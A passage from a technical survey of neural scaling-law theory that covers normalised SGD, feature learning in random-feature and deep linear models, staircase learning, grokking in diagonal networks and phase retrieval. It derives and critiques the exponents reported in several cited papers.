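With a small batch, noise stops the growth earlier, at what Lavie and colleagues call the edge of stochastic stability. For a very wide student, this edge is where the sum of K reaches 1. If b is above ½, noise sets the limit for batches smaller than about √N.

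A student with fewer features than the target has an error it cannot remove, and this error keeps producing gradients from batch to batch. For small η, the squared gradient settles at about L(N) Σ_k λ_k/B, and η_eff settles at η√(B/(L(N) Σ_k λ_k)), usually before reaching either stability limit.

The benefit of a larger batch depends on which of these limits applies. At the stochastic edge, doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps, so total computation barely changes. The relative loss of efficiency is about B(Σλ_k²/(Σλ_k)² + 1/N). The first term in the bracket is only 1/d for a flat spectrum, but it is 0.4 for b = 2, where the advantage disappears once the batch exceeds a few samples. In the width-limited case, doubling the batch reduces the number of steps only by a factor of √2 and so raises total computation by the same factor. At the deterministic edge, it saves no steps.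 In the width-limited case, widening the student can sometimes save enough steps to offset the extra computation per step, but only if b is above 2.

The acceleration looks less impressive against well-tuned SGD. In their simulations, Lavie and colleagues ran ordinary SGD at a constant learning rate equal to the initial η_eff, which is far below the limit. Without batch noise, SGD run just below the limit from the first step would always be further along the same path than normalised SGD. Once η_eff has levelled off, normalised SGD behaves like SGD with a constant rate, and its exponent returns to β. The rule's practical advantage is that it finds a large stable learning rate without tuning.

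### A test on image data, and practical optimisers

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory on linearised residual networks, which are image-recognition networks whose features stay fixed at their initial values. The networks learned to tell animals from objects in five million images, seeing each image once. The networks had between 1,120 and about 4.1 million parameters, and the batch size ranged from 2 to 10,000.

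Measurements of the infinite-width kernel gave b = 1.81 and β = 0.095, so the theory predicts that the loss falls as t^(−0.21) at first and as t^(−0.095) after η_eff reaches its limit. The measured curves followed both slopes. An infinite-width kernel has infinitely many eigenfunctions, so every finite network has fewer features than the target. This rules out the stochastic edge, and with it the case where larger batches need almost no extra computation. As predicted, the smallest batches used the least computation.

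These experiments are good evidence that the equations work for real images, whose features are not Gaussian. They provide little evidence about ordinary training, because the linearised networks cannot learn features.

Normalised SGD is also much simpler than the optimisers researchers use for large models. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes, which changes the direction of the overall step as well as its length. Muon, a newer optimiser, also changes the direction. The signSGD results described earlier suggest that such changes alone can alter the scaling law. Training runs also usually lower the base learning rate towards the end, which counteracts the growth of η_eff.

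The model most closely resembles real training at the edge of stability, which it reaches because the step size grows while the curvature stays fixed. In ordinary gradient descent, the step size is fixed and the largest curvature often rises until it reaches the stability limit, which a model with fixed features cannot reproduce. Lavie and colleagues use normalised SGD to study one mechanism and do not recommend it as a practical optimiser.

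## How feature learning changes the exponents

Networks that learn features tend to train faster than lazy ones, and researchers have measured larger compute exponents on real data than the random-feature model predicts. In their paper on feature learning, Bordelon and colleagues kept the model's target and kernel spectrum but trained the mixing matrix A along with the readout weights.

### A mixing matrix that trains

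The student is now

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i w_i Σ_k A_ik(t) ψ_k(x),

and its error is h(t) = w* − A(t)ᵀw(t)/N. Each step uses a new batch of B samples, whose features form the rows of Ψ, and changes both sets of weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η A(t) (ΨᵀΨ/B) h(t),

A(t+1) = A(t) + ηκ w(t) h(t)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ/B) (A(0)ᵀA(0)/N).

The feature-learning strength κ sets how fast A moves. At κ = 0 it stays fixed, and the model is lazy.

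The last factor in the rule for A confines the updates to the span of the N features that the student started with, so the student can recombine and reweight them but cannot acquire new ones. Without this factor, the rule would be ordinary SGD, and model size would never limit the loss, because even a student with N = 1 could align its single feature, Σ_k A_1k ψ_k, with the target until it fitted the target completely. Bordelon and colleagues show that including the factor is equivalent to freezing A(0) and training an extra N × N matrix, initially the identity, between A(0) and the readout weights. N still stands for the parameter count of the network that the model represents, so computation is still F = Nt.

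### From a fixed matrix to two-time equations

Under lazy gradient flow, dh/dt = −Mh with a constant matrix M, so the transform of h is (iω + M)^(−1) h(0). The inverse (iω + M)^(−1) is called the resolvent, and random matrix theory gives its average. Once A trains, M depends on the weights, and therefore on the whole history of h, so there is no longer a fixed matrix to invert.

DMFT still works because the randomness enters only through A(0) and the batches. Let g(t) = A(0)(ΨᵀΨ/B)h(t), the direction in which w would move if A had stayed fixed. Adding up the past updates of A and substituting them into the rule for w gives

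w(t+1) = w(t) + η g(t) + η²κ Σ_(s<t) G(t,s) w(s), with G(t,s) = g(t) · g(s)/N.

For large N the correlation function G stops being random, and the cavity argument applies as before. In the time-by-time matrices used above for normalised SGD, with Θ(t,s) = η for s < t, the response equations become

H_k = (1 + λ_k S R_3)^(−1), R_3 = 1 − (1/N) Σ_k (1 − H_k),

S = (1 − ηκΘG)^(−1) Θ + ηκ C_w,

where C_w(t,s) = w(t) · w(s)/N, and S uses only the entries of G and C_w with s < t. At κ = 0, S equals Θ and the lazy equations return. Otherwise the responses depend on the correlations, so one has to solve for both together, and neither depends only on the lag. Bordelon and colleagues solved the equations numerically and compared them with averages over 32 simulations, for students with between 16 and 2,048 features. The loss curves agreed closely.

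### The new time exponent

The long-time behaviour is simplest when N and B are infinite and the steps are small. The kernel then has two parts, one from training w and one from training A. The second part is proportional to |w|², because a small change in a feature affects the output more when its readout weight is large. If the readout weights start at zero, then approximately

dh_k/dt = −m(t) λ_k h_k, m(t) = 1 + κ|w(t)|²/N,

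d(|w|²/N)/dt = 2 Σ_k λ_k (w*_k − h_k) h_k.

This leaves out a spike that grows in the kernel along the target direction. Bordelon and colleagues find that the spike contributes less to the late decay of the loss than the growth in overall scale does.

Modes that the student has already learned contribute almost nothing to the last sum, and neither do modes it has barely begun to learn. The sum comes mostly from the modes in between and is proportional to the loss. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ) with χ below 1. Then m(t) grows as κt^(1−χ), and integrating it gives

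h_k(t) ≈ w*_k exp(−λ_k [t + κ t^(2−χ)]),

without constants. At late times the second term in the bracket is larger, so the student has learned the modes up to about k = t^((2−χ)/b). The variance of the remaining modes is t^(−β(2−χ)). For this to match the assumed t^(−χ),

χ = β(2 − χ), so χ = 2β/(1 + β).

The solution is below 1 only if β is. For β above 1 the loss falls so fast that |w|² approaches a finite limit and m(t) levels off, which leaves the lazy exponent β. Both cases fit into one formula:

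χ = β · max(1, 2/(1 + β)).

Bordelon and colleagues first reached this result by successive approximation. They used the lazy loss curve to estimate how the kernel grows, used that growth to correct the loss curve, and repeated. For β = 0.4 the estimates of χ are 0.40, 0.64, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.57. Each round multiplies the error by −β, so the estimates converge for every hard task, but the estimate after the first correction is too high.

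Their formulas for the effect of κ need correcting. They give a start time of order κ^(−1/(1−χ)) for the new power law and a constant of κ^(−β), but the derivation ignores how κ affects the constant in front of t^(−χ). Once the growing part of the kernel dominates, κ and t appear in the equations only as √κ t. The loss is therefore proportional to κ^(−β/(1+β)) t^(−χ), and the new power law starts at a time of order κ^(−1/(1−β)). For β = 0.4 and κ = 0.01, that is about 2,200, whereas the original formula gives about 46,000. The exponent is the same for every κ above zero.

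### Why only hard tasks gain

For tasks with β > 1, Σ_k (w*_k)² is finite, so the target lies in the initial kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The readout weights stop growing at a finite size. Feature learning speeds up every mode by the same constant factor, which lowers the loss without changing its exponent.

On a hard task the sum is infinite. The readout weights keep growing as long as the student keeps learning, and the kernel grows with them. In two-layer linear networks without the projection, Bordelon and colleagues saw |w|² level off on the easy task and grow as t^(1−χ) on the hard task.

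The time exponent improves by a factor of 2/(1 + β), which is 1.43 for β = 0.4 and approaches 2 as β goes to zero. In this limit the task is very hard and the loss barely falls, so |w|² grows at a nearly constant rate. The kernel then grows in proportion to t and its integral in proportion to t², so t² replaces t in the lazy loss curve.

### Four terms and a compute budget

Every mode decays as exp(−λ_k τ), with τ = ∫m dt. A lazy student follows the same path with τ = t, so feature learning changes the scaling with time by speeding up the clock. Without constants, τ grows as t^(max(1, 2/(1+β))), and the loss is

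L ≈ τ^(−β) + N^(−b·min(β,1)) + (1/N) τ^(−(1−1/b)) + (η/B) τ^(−(2−1/b)).

These are the four terms from lazy training: the time limit, the size limit, the finite-width transient and the batch noise. (Bordelon and colleagues again write min(β,2) in the size limit, which leaves out the variance. Their appendix also gives the batch-noise term an exponent of 1 − 1/b where the main text has 2 − 1/b, and only the latter agrees with Paquette's result for lazy training.)

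The size limit is the same as before because the span of the student's features does not change. Given enough time, a lazy student and a feature-learning one both reach the best function in that span. Bordelon and colleagues also find the same exponent for the amount of data when samples repeat.

On hard tasks the compute-optimal rule again balances the time limit against the size limit, now with r_t = χ:

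N ~ F^(2/(2+b(1+β))), t ~ F^(b(1+β)/(2+b(1+β))).

The exponents for the loss against computation are:

| Task | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: β < 1 | bβ/(1+b) | 2bβ/(2+b(1+β)) |
| Easy: 1 < β < 2 − 1/b | bβ/(1+bβ) | bβ/(1+bβ) |
| Very easy: β > 2 − 1/b | 1 − 1/(2b) | 1 − 1/(2b) |

In simulations with κ = 0.75, the best loss for each amount of computation fell with the predicted exponents. In a very easy case, with β = 3.6, the loss first fell as t^(−β), then followed the batch-noise term and finally the finite-width transient.

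For the earlier example, with b = 1.25 and β = 0.4, feature learning changes all but one of the exponents:

| Quantity | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against time | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Loss against model size | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss against computation | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Best training time against computation | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Best model size against computation | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With ten times the computation, it is now best to train a model 3.4 times as large for 2.9 times as long, which lowers the reducible loss by 46%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 13 times the computation, compared with 23 times for the lazy student. Model size should grow faster with computation than it does for the lazy student because the student now runs out of features sooner, after a time of order N^0.875 instead of N^1.25.

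The compute exponent improves less than the time exponent because feature learning does not change the limit set by model size. Here the compute exponent rises by a factor of 1.2. Even as β goes to zero, the factor is only 2(1+b)/(2+b), or 1.38 for b = 1.25, and it approaches 2 only if b is also large.

With feature learning, the best training time grows faster than the best model size only if b(1 + β) is above 2, a condition that does not apply in lazy training. Hoffmann's equal split requires b(1 + β) = 2, so b = 1.43 when β = 0.4, whereas the lazy theory needs b close to 1. Feature learning still cannot reproduce Kaplan's F^0.73 scaling for model size, because the exponent for N stays below 2/3 for any b above 1.

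### Further predictions

Bordelon and colleagues expect some of the model's qualitative predictions to hold more widely than its exact exponents. One such prediction is that feature learning improves the exponent only when β is below 1. Measured values of β for real data are usually below 1, so lazy theory should generally underestimate how fast real networks improve.

They also predict that batch noise hardly matters on hard tasks, as in lazy training. This agrees with experiments in which SGD noise had little effect on single-pass training. In simulations of the model at β = 0.5, with batches of 1 to 64 samples, small batches raised the loss but did not noticeably change its slope.

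A third prediction is that an architecture with a better exponent in lazy training should also have a better one when it learns features, since χ increases with β. Researchers could then compare architectures by their initial kernels, using little compute. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs much more testing.

### The cost of a growing kernel

These exponents assume very small steps. On a hard task, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel grows at least in proportion to m(t), so training at a fixed learning rate eventually reaches the edge of stability, as ordinary networks often do. For β = 0.4 and κ of order one, if the learning rate is one hundredth of the initial limit, the kernel can grow a hundredfold before this happens, which takes a time of order 46,000. Noise from recent batches also grows relative to the loss, as ηm(t)/B, so training with small batches can become unstable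 earlier.

The comparison with lazy training therefore depends on the learning rate. Bordelon and colleagues compare students with the same η. If the speed-up comes only from the overall scale of the kernel, as in the derivation above, raising the learning rate in proportion to m(t) would give a lazy student the same speed-up. As in the comparison with normalised SGD, a lazy student trained just below the stability limit from the first step would always be ahead of the feature-learning student. In this model, feature learning improves the exponent at a fixed small learning rate, but this does not show that learned features outperform a well-tuned lazy student.

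### More layers

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, derived DMFT equations for linear networks of any depth under ordinary gradient descent. They concluded that the exponent on hard tasks is 2β/(1 + β) at every depth. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, proved otherwise. For gradient flow on unlimited data, a network with D layers has the exponent

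Dβ/(1 + (D − 1)β) for β < 1.

For two layers the exponent is 2β/(1 + β), so the theorem also confirms the exponent that Bordelon and colleagues found by a scaling argument. At β = 0.4, the exponent is 0.67 with three layers and 0.73 with four, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. The factor of two for very hard tasks is specific to two-layer networks and becomes a factor of D with D layers. For β above 1, the exponent stays at β regardless of depth.

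The proof uses the same change of clock. Let θ be the weight vector of the whole network, the product of its layers. On the clock τ, the loss falls as τ^(−β) and |θ|² grows as τ^(1−β) at any depth. But the layers share the growth equally, so each has a size of |θ|^(1/D), and the kernel contains the squared sizes of D − 1 of them. The clock therefore runs at the rate

dτ/dt ~ |θ|^(2−2/D) ~ τ^((1−β)(1−1/D)),

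and integrating this gives the exponent. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the earlier analysis had used the two-layer relation between the kernel and the weights for deeper networks as well.

The benefit of depth may be hard to see in practice. If the weights start at a small scale s, the power law in a network with three or more layers begins only after a time of order s^(−(D−2)). With weights of ordinary size this delay disappears, but the power law still ends at about τ = d^b, when the network reaches the smallest eigenvalue. By then each layer has grown only by a factor of order d^(b(1−β)/(2D)), which is about 5 for two layers and 2.3 for four when b = 1.25, β = 0.4 and d = 8,192. In Watanabe's simulations, the fitted exponents approached the predicted ones as d increased, but more slowly for deeper networks.

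The prediction about how architectures rank can also fail when their depths differ. A four-layer linear network with β = 0.40 has an exponent of 0.73, while a two-layer one with β = 0.45 has an exponent of 0.62, although the two-layer network would have the larger exponent in lazy training.

Depth can also limit performance separately from width. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a linear version of attention, the operation by which Transformers combine information from different tokens. The model solves a new regression problem from the examples in its input, without changing its weights. When the input covariance varies from problem to problem, the loss has separate power-law terms for width and depth, so the parameter count alone does not determine it.

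### Other losses, optimisers and features

The trainable model uses square loss and plain SGD, whereas language models use cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Cross-entropy can produce a power law of its own. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), the loss falls roughly as t^(−1/3) when a network must learn a sharply peaked distribution through a softmax, the function that turns its outputs into probabilities. The exponent is about the same under SGD and Adam.

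Theories of adaptive optimisers still mostly use fixed features. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* finds that SignSGD has a steeper compute law than SGD when batch noise limits the loss. It conjectures that Adam follows the same law if it averages squared gradients over a long enough time, and the exponents measured for Adam fitted well. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) excludes feature learning to treat each optimiser as a fixed transformation of the gradient. Neither paper shows whether the gain from feature learning on hard tasks persists with other optimisers.

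The restriction to the initial features is probably the most serious, since it is what allows the initial kernel to determine all the exponents. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, removed it. Their target is a sum of nonlinear neurons,

y(x) = Σ_p a_p σ(v_p · x), with a_p ~ p^(−q) and q > ½,

where the directions v_p are perpendicular and the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The initial kernel cannot tell these directions apart, so its spectrum contains no information about the order in which the student will learn them. The student has to turn its own neurons towards them. Ren and colleagues proved that it learns neuron p after a time proportional to p^q, apart from logarithmic factors. By time t it has learned about t^(1/q) neurons, and the loss falls as t^(−(2−1/q)) until it reaches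 a limit of m^(−(2q−1)) set by the student's width m. Both exponents come from the sizes of the target's components alone.

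## Features learned one after another

A random-feature student learns all its modes from the start, each at its own rate. A network that learns features can instead learn them one at a time, with each staying near zero for a long time and then growing quickly before the next makes progress. The loss curve then alternates between plateaus and drops. Mean-field equations give the timing of these steps in a few small models, and many steps can add up to a power law.

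### Polynomials of increasing degree

Berthier and colleagues studied a target that depends on the input through a single direction,

y = g(w* · x),

where w* has length one and the d inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The student is the two-layer network f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x), with each w_i also held at length one. It follows gradient flow on the test loss, as if data were unlimited, and its readout weights a_i learn 1/ε times faster than its first-layer weights.

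Any reasonable function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of Hermite polynomials, one for each degree k, which are uncorrelated with one another. Let g_k and σ_k be the coefficients of g and σ in this expansion, and let z_i = w_i · w* be the alignment of neuron i with the target direction. In a wide network with many inputs, the overlap between two neurons is close to z_i z_j, because apart from their shared component along w* they point in independent random directions. The m(d + 1) weights then reduce to 2m variables. The test loss is Σ_k e_k², where

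e_k = g_k − (σ_k/m) Σ_j a_j z_j^k

is the part of the degree-k component still to learn. Gradient flow on half this loss gives

ε da_i/dt = Σ_k σ_k z_i^k e_k,

dz_i/dt = a_i (1 − z_i²) Σ_k k σ_k z_i^(k−1) e_k.

These are one-time equations, with no memory term, because training never reuses an example.

The network learns the components in order of increasing degree. A random direction in high dimension is almost perpendicular to w*, so every z_i starts near zero. The degree-k component acts on a_i through z_i^k and on z_i through z_i^(k−1), so high-degree components have almost no influence until lower-degree ones have aligned the neurons more closely with w*.

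The constant component needs no alignment. The average readout weight reaches the value that fits it, g_0/σ_0, in a time of order ε. For the linear component, a neuron's alignment and its readout weight amplify each other, as in the example used earlier to illustrate matching. The learned fraction p of this component then follows an S-shaped curve:

dp/dt = (2|σ_1 g_1|/√ε) p(1 − p).

For a higher degree l, comparing sizes is enough. The network has learned the component once a z^l is of order one, where a and z are now typical sizes. Both equations produce a substantial change over the same time T if εa/T is comparable to z^l and z/T to a z^(l−1). Solving these conditions gives

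z ~ ε^(1/(2(l+1))), a ~ ε^(−l/(2(l+1))), T ~ ε^(1/(l+1)).

T is the duration of the drop in the loss. The wait before it is longer, because the previous stage leaves a and z too small by a factor of ε^(1/(2l(l+1))), and they grow slowly from there. Including this delay, the drop comes at a time of order ε^(1/(2l)). With constants omitted, the timescales are:

| Component | Time of the drop | Duration of the drop | Time for ε = 10^(−6) | Duration for ε = 10^(−6) |
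|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | ε | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Linear | ¼ √ε log(1/ε) | √ε | 0.0035 | 0.001 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/3) | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | ε^(1/4) | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Degree l | ε^(1/(2l)) | ε^(1/(l+1)) | | |

None of these times depends on the input dimension d, whereas a lazy network takes a time of order d^l to learn the degree-l component. The network can achieve this with neurons that align only weakly with the target. For ε = 10^(−6), it fits the quadratic component with readout weights of order 100 on neurons whose alignment is about 0.1.

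The steps are well separated only if ε is extremely small. At ε = 10^(−6), the cubic component takes about three times as long to learn as the quadratic one. A tenfold difference would require ε = 10^(−12), or 10^(−24) between degrees three and four. Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations for a quadratic target with coefficients 1, −1 and −2/3, using ten neurons with the activation max(0, x). The theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1.44 and 0.44. The phases were clearly separate at ε = 10^(−6), but higher degrees would have taken too long to simulate.

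### What is proved about this order

Berthier and colleagues proved that the reduced equations describe the network over any fixed time as m and d grow. The timescales for the constant and linear components come from the non-rigorous matching method described earlier, and those for higher degrees are conjectured. A theorem about a single step supports the conjecture. It assumes that the activation contains only degree l and that a and z start at the sizes predicted for the end of the previous step. If enough neurons also start with suitable signs, the drop occurs at the predicted time and lasts as long as predicted.

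This condition on the signs is the main gap. A neuron helps the network learn degree l only if σ_l g_l a_i z_i^l is positive. While z_i is small, z_i² − lεa_i² stays constant. If this quantity is positive, a neuron with the wrong sign can recover, because a_i passes through zero and changes sign while z_i is still nonzero. If it is negative, z_i shrinks to zero and the neuron drops out. If every neuron drops out, the network never learns degree l or anything above it. The authors expect suitable starting weights to prevent this, but they have not proved it, and in simulations with few neurons the network failed to learn some components.

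They also proved that the order fails for some targets and activations. If σ_k is zero, the network can never learn the degree-k component. The odd coefficients of max(0, x) beyond the first are all zero, so the simulated network could not have learned a cubic component. If g_0 and g_1 are both zero, the neurons stay at zero alignment in the limit of infinite d.

Where the order does hold, another theorem shows that single-pass SGD reaches any fixed accuracy with a number of samples proportional to d. Lazy training needs more than d^l samples to learn the component of degree l.

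### One coordinate at a time

Diagonal linear networks show similar steps in a model with limited data. They perform linear regression, but each weight is a difference of squares:

f(x) = Σ_k w_k x_k, w_k = (u_k² − v_k²)/2.

Training changes u_k and v_k, which all start at the same value s, so every w_k starts at zero. There may also be weight decay of strength λ, which steadily shrinks u_k and v_k. (Without a subscript, λ is not an eigenvalue.)

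Nishiyama and Imaizumi, in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the two-time DMFT equations for P samples and d inputs at a fixed ratio. Their equation for a typical weight is closely related to the one for ordinary regression. Let F(t) be the force on a weight in regression, including the memory integral and the noise, so that dw/dt = F(t) there. In the diagonal network,

dw/dt = √(w² + s⁴ e^(−2λt)) F(t) − λw.

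The square root equals (u² + v²)/2. It makes a weight near zero slow to move if s is small, and it lets the weight speed up as it grows. For any given force the equation has the solution

w(t) = s² e^(−λt) sinh(∫_0^t F(t') dt').

With unlimited data, F reduces to w* − w, where w* is the target weight, and the resulting one-time equation is enough to find the timescales.

Suppose s is small. At first F is close to w*, so w ≈ s² e^(−λt) sinh(w* t). Weights whose targets exceed λ in size grow exponentially at the rate |w*| − λ, and the others decay. All of them are still of order s², so the loss hardly changes. Nishiyama and Imaizumi call this plateau the search phase. A growing weight becomes comparable to its target at about

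t = 2 log(1/s)/(|w*| − λ),

then rises quickly and settles at |w*| − λ, with the sign of its target. Larger targets come first. For s = 0.01 and no weight decay, the unlimited-data equation gives:

| Target weight w* | Time to reach half of w* | Time to rise from 10% to 90% of w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.25 | 34.1 | 17.6 |

Ordinary regression with the same inputs would learn all three weights at the same rate. The separation comes entirely from writing each weight as a difference of squares. But the separation is weak, because the waiting time grows only as log(1/s) while the rise time does not depend on s. For the first weight to rise in a tenth of its waiting time, s would have to be about 4 × 10^(−10).

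Limited data also disturb the order. At the start, the force on a weight is w* plus Gaussian noise with variance d/P times the test loss before training. If one target weight in ten is 1 and the rest are 0, the labels have no noise, and there are half as many samples as input dimensions, this Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. As a result, many weights that should stay at zero begin to grow. The two-time equations track how the force on these weights changes as the student fits the larger weights.

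### Grokking

In some experiments, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Researchers call this grokking. The diagonal network reproduces it when s is large and there is weight decay.

For large s, the square root is close to s², and the network behaves as ordinary regression sped up by a factor of s². This is lazy training, and it ends after a time of order s^(−2). With fewer samples than inputs, the student has then memorised the training data. But the term s² e^(−λt) keeps shrinking, and at

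t ≈ 2 log(s)/λ

it is of order one. From then on, the equation is approximately dw/dt = |w|F − λw. Weights that the data do not support strongly enough decay to zero, and the rest converge to the solution of regression with a penalty on Σ|w_k|, which favours sparse answers.

With s = 10, λ = 0.1, the same sparse target and again half as many samples as inputs, the test loss starts at 0.1. By t = 0.2, the train loss is below a thousandth of its starting value, while the test loss has levelled off at 0.05. The transition comes at about t = 46. Nishiyama and Imaizumi's equations for the end point give a final test loss of 0.0025, a twentieth of its plateau value. The train loss rises slightly, to 0.0013, because weight decay no longer allows a perfect fit.

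The unlimited-data equation gives the same transition time, but the test loss rises because a weight with w* = 1 first converges to 1 and later falls to 0.9. In this model, late generalisation therefore needs both weight decay and limited data. It also needs a sparse target, because otherwise a preference for sparse answers would not help.

The paper describes the transition as sharp because its duration does not grow with s. The duration does depend on λ, since s² e^(−λt) shrinks by a factor of e in a time of 1/λ. In the example, the change takes a few tens of time units after a wait of 46. It looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic time axis, where the memorisation at t = 0.2 is far to the left. In simulations with 200 inputs, the transitions for different s lined up once time was divided by log(s).

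### Better solutions take longer

When the diagonal network has fewer training samples than inputs, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Even without weight decay, gradient flow converges to a particular one, which depends on s. For large s, it is the solution with the smallest Σw_k², as in ordinary regression. As s shrinks, it approaches the one with the smallest Σ|w_k|, which is better if the target is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues proved this in 2020 for any data set. DMFT also predicts the resulting test loss for random data.

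It also gives the speed of convergence. The train loss approaches its final value as e^(−2rt), and the rate r depends on the final weights. With a = √(w² + s⁴) and angle brackets for an average over the weights, one first finds the number U that satisfies

⟨(a/(U + a))²⟩ = P/d,

and then r = U [(d/P) ⟨a/(U + a)⟩ − 1]. For large s, every a is close to s², and r = s² (1 − √(d/P))², which is the slowest rate of ordinary regression multiplied by s². With twice as many inputs as samples, r is 0.17 s². Nishiyama and Imaizumi showed from these formulas that r always increases with s and tends to zero as s does.

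A small s thus gives a lower final test loss on sparse targets but slows convergence, even long after the initial plateau. The weights that end near zero are the slow ones, because the square root there can be as small as s². With more samples than inputs, s still affects the speed, but there is only one solution to reach, so a larger s does not raise the final test loss.

With weight decay, convergence is slower than any exponential because some weights lie arbitrarily close to the threshold between surviving and decaying, and these settle arbitrarily slowly.

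In tests with 500 inputs, the final losses and convergence rates agreed well with the theory for both binary and Gaussian inputs. The paper also reports a test on 100 samples and 200 features drawn at random from a gene-expression data set. The final test losses again matched the theory, and the convergence rates still increased with s, but the networks converged somewhat faster than predicted. The paper attributes this difference to the way correlations between the features were removed, since those correlations could be estimated from only 801 samples. Because the correlations were removed, the test shows that the equations tolerate heavy-tailed inputs, but not that they would describe data with a realistic spectrum.

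Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved that the DMFT equations hold up to any fixed time for a version of the network that cuts off very large weights. They derived the timescales, end points and convergence rates from those equations, but without full rigour.

### How steps add up to a power law

A long series of delayed steps can look like a power law. Suppose a diagonal network has target weights w*_k = k^(−q) with q above ½, unlimited data, small s and no weight decay. Weight k is then learned at a time proportional to k^q, apart from logarithms, so the wait for a component is inversely proportional to its size, as in the two-layer networks of Ren and colleagues described earlier. The loss also follows the same power law as in those networks, t^(−(2−1/q)).

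The steps soon become hard to see. The loss left after k components is of order k^(−(2q−1)), so learning component k removes a fraction of about (2q − 1)/k of it. The next component is learned later by a fraction of about q/k. For q = 1, the first step removes 61% of the loss, the tenth about 10% and the hundredth 1%. A few dozen components are enough for the curve to look smooth, but the power law lasts only while components remain to be learned. Extending it over a thousandfold range of times requires 1,000^(1/q) times as many learned components.

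The sizes must also span a wide range, because if they differed only by constant factors, all the steps would come at comparable times. Earlier theories did not cover such a range efficiently, and one required the student's width to grow exponentially with the reciprocal of the smallest size. Ren and colleagues needed only slightly more than one student neuron for each target neuron learned. Their proof relies on training both layers together. Once the student has fitted a target neuron, that neuron's contribution disappears from the error and no longer attracts other student neurons.

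Individual steps are much sharper here than in the diagonal network. Ren's group assumed an activation whose lowest Hermite degree, apart from the constant, is an even number 2I of at least four. The alignment v of a student neuron with a target neuron of size a then grows as

dv/dt ∝ a v^(2I−1),

starting from about 1/√d. The wait is proportional to d^(I−1)/a. For degree four, three quarters of it passes before v has doubled, and 99% before v has grown tenfold. The final rise takes a vanishing share of the time as d increases, whereas in the diagonal network that share shrinks only as 1/log(1/s).

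Ren and colleagues proved that the different directions evolve almost independently. They did not use two-time equations, since every SGD step in their model has a new sample, and they had no small closed set of one-time equations, because the number of target neurons grows with d.

The polynomial steps described by Berthier and colleagues would not combine into a power law in the same way. The step of degree l occurs at time ε^(1/(2l)), so the steps crowd together just below t = 1 as l increases. If this formula held for every degree and the coefficients g_l fell as a power of l, the loss would follow a power of log(1/t) instead of a power of t. This mechanism can therefore explain a few early plateaus, but not a power law over long training times.

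### A single escape followed by a power law

A nonlinear model can also produce a power law without a series of separate steps. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, studied phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that lose its sign:

y = (w* · x)².

The student has the same form, with weights w in place of w*. The inputs are Gaussian, and their variances follow a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−b) with b above 1 and Σλ_i = 1. The loss under gradient flow on unlimited data depends on only two numbers, the alignment A = Σ_i λ_i w_i w*_i and the size B = Σ_i λ_i w_i². With the target scaled so that Σ_i λ_i (w*_i)² = 1, each weight obeys

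dw_i/dt = 4λ_i (1 − 3B) w_i + 8λ_i A w*_i.

If all the variances were equal, A and B would obey two closed equations. With unequal variances, the equation for A contains Σλ_i² w_i w*_i, the equation for that sum contains Σλ_i³ w_i w*_i, and so on without end. The result is an infinite hierarchy of one-time equations. One can also eliminate the individual weights, which puts a memory integral into the equation for A. While B is small,

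A(t) = A_0(t) + ∫_0^t K(t − t') A(t') dt', K(τ) = 8 Σ_i λ_i² (w*_i)² e^(4λ_i τ),

where A_0 depends on the starting weights. This memory has nothing to do with reused data. It arises because A combines directions that learn at different speeds.

Braun and colleagues divide training into three phases. In one of them, the escape, A grows exponentially from about 1/√d to a constant in a time of order log d. Unequal variances speed up the escape because the strongest directions grow fast. With b = 2 and equal target weights, the equation for A gives a growth rate of about 5.5. If the same total variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the rate would be 0.012.

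In the next phase, A and B approach 1, and the equation for each weight becomes roughly dw_i/dt = 8λ_i (w*_i − w_i), as in lazy training. The variance still to learn and the loss therefore fall as t^(−β), where β = 1 − 1/b for a target whose weights are all of similar size. By this estimate, A comes within a small δ of 1 after a time of order δ^(−b/(b−1)). The theorem of Braun and colleagues gives a much looser upper bound, of order δ^(−2b/(b−1)) log(1/δ). For b = 2 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is of order 100 and the bound is of order 23,000.

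The last phase is visible only in the error of the weights, the average of (w_i − w*_i)². Weak and strong directions count equally in this average, so it stays near its starting value until the student has learned a sizeable share of all d directions. For b = 2 and d = 1,000, the weakest direction takes about 200,000 time units to learn, while the escape is over within a few units. Simulations with these values showed all three phases.

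## Slow weight growth and the delay of overfitting

The nonlinear networks of the previous section had unlimited data or saw each example only once, so they could not overfit. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses DMFT to follow a network from feature learning into overfitting as it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of noisy examples. Montanari and Urbani attribute the delay to the second-layer weights, which must be large for the network to fit noise and, if they start small, need a time of order m to grow. The time needed to learn the features does not depend on m.

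### The model and its unit of time

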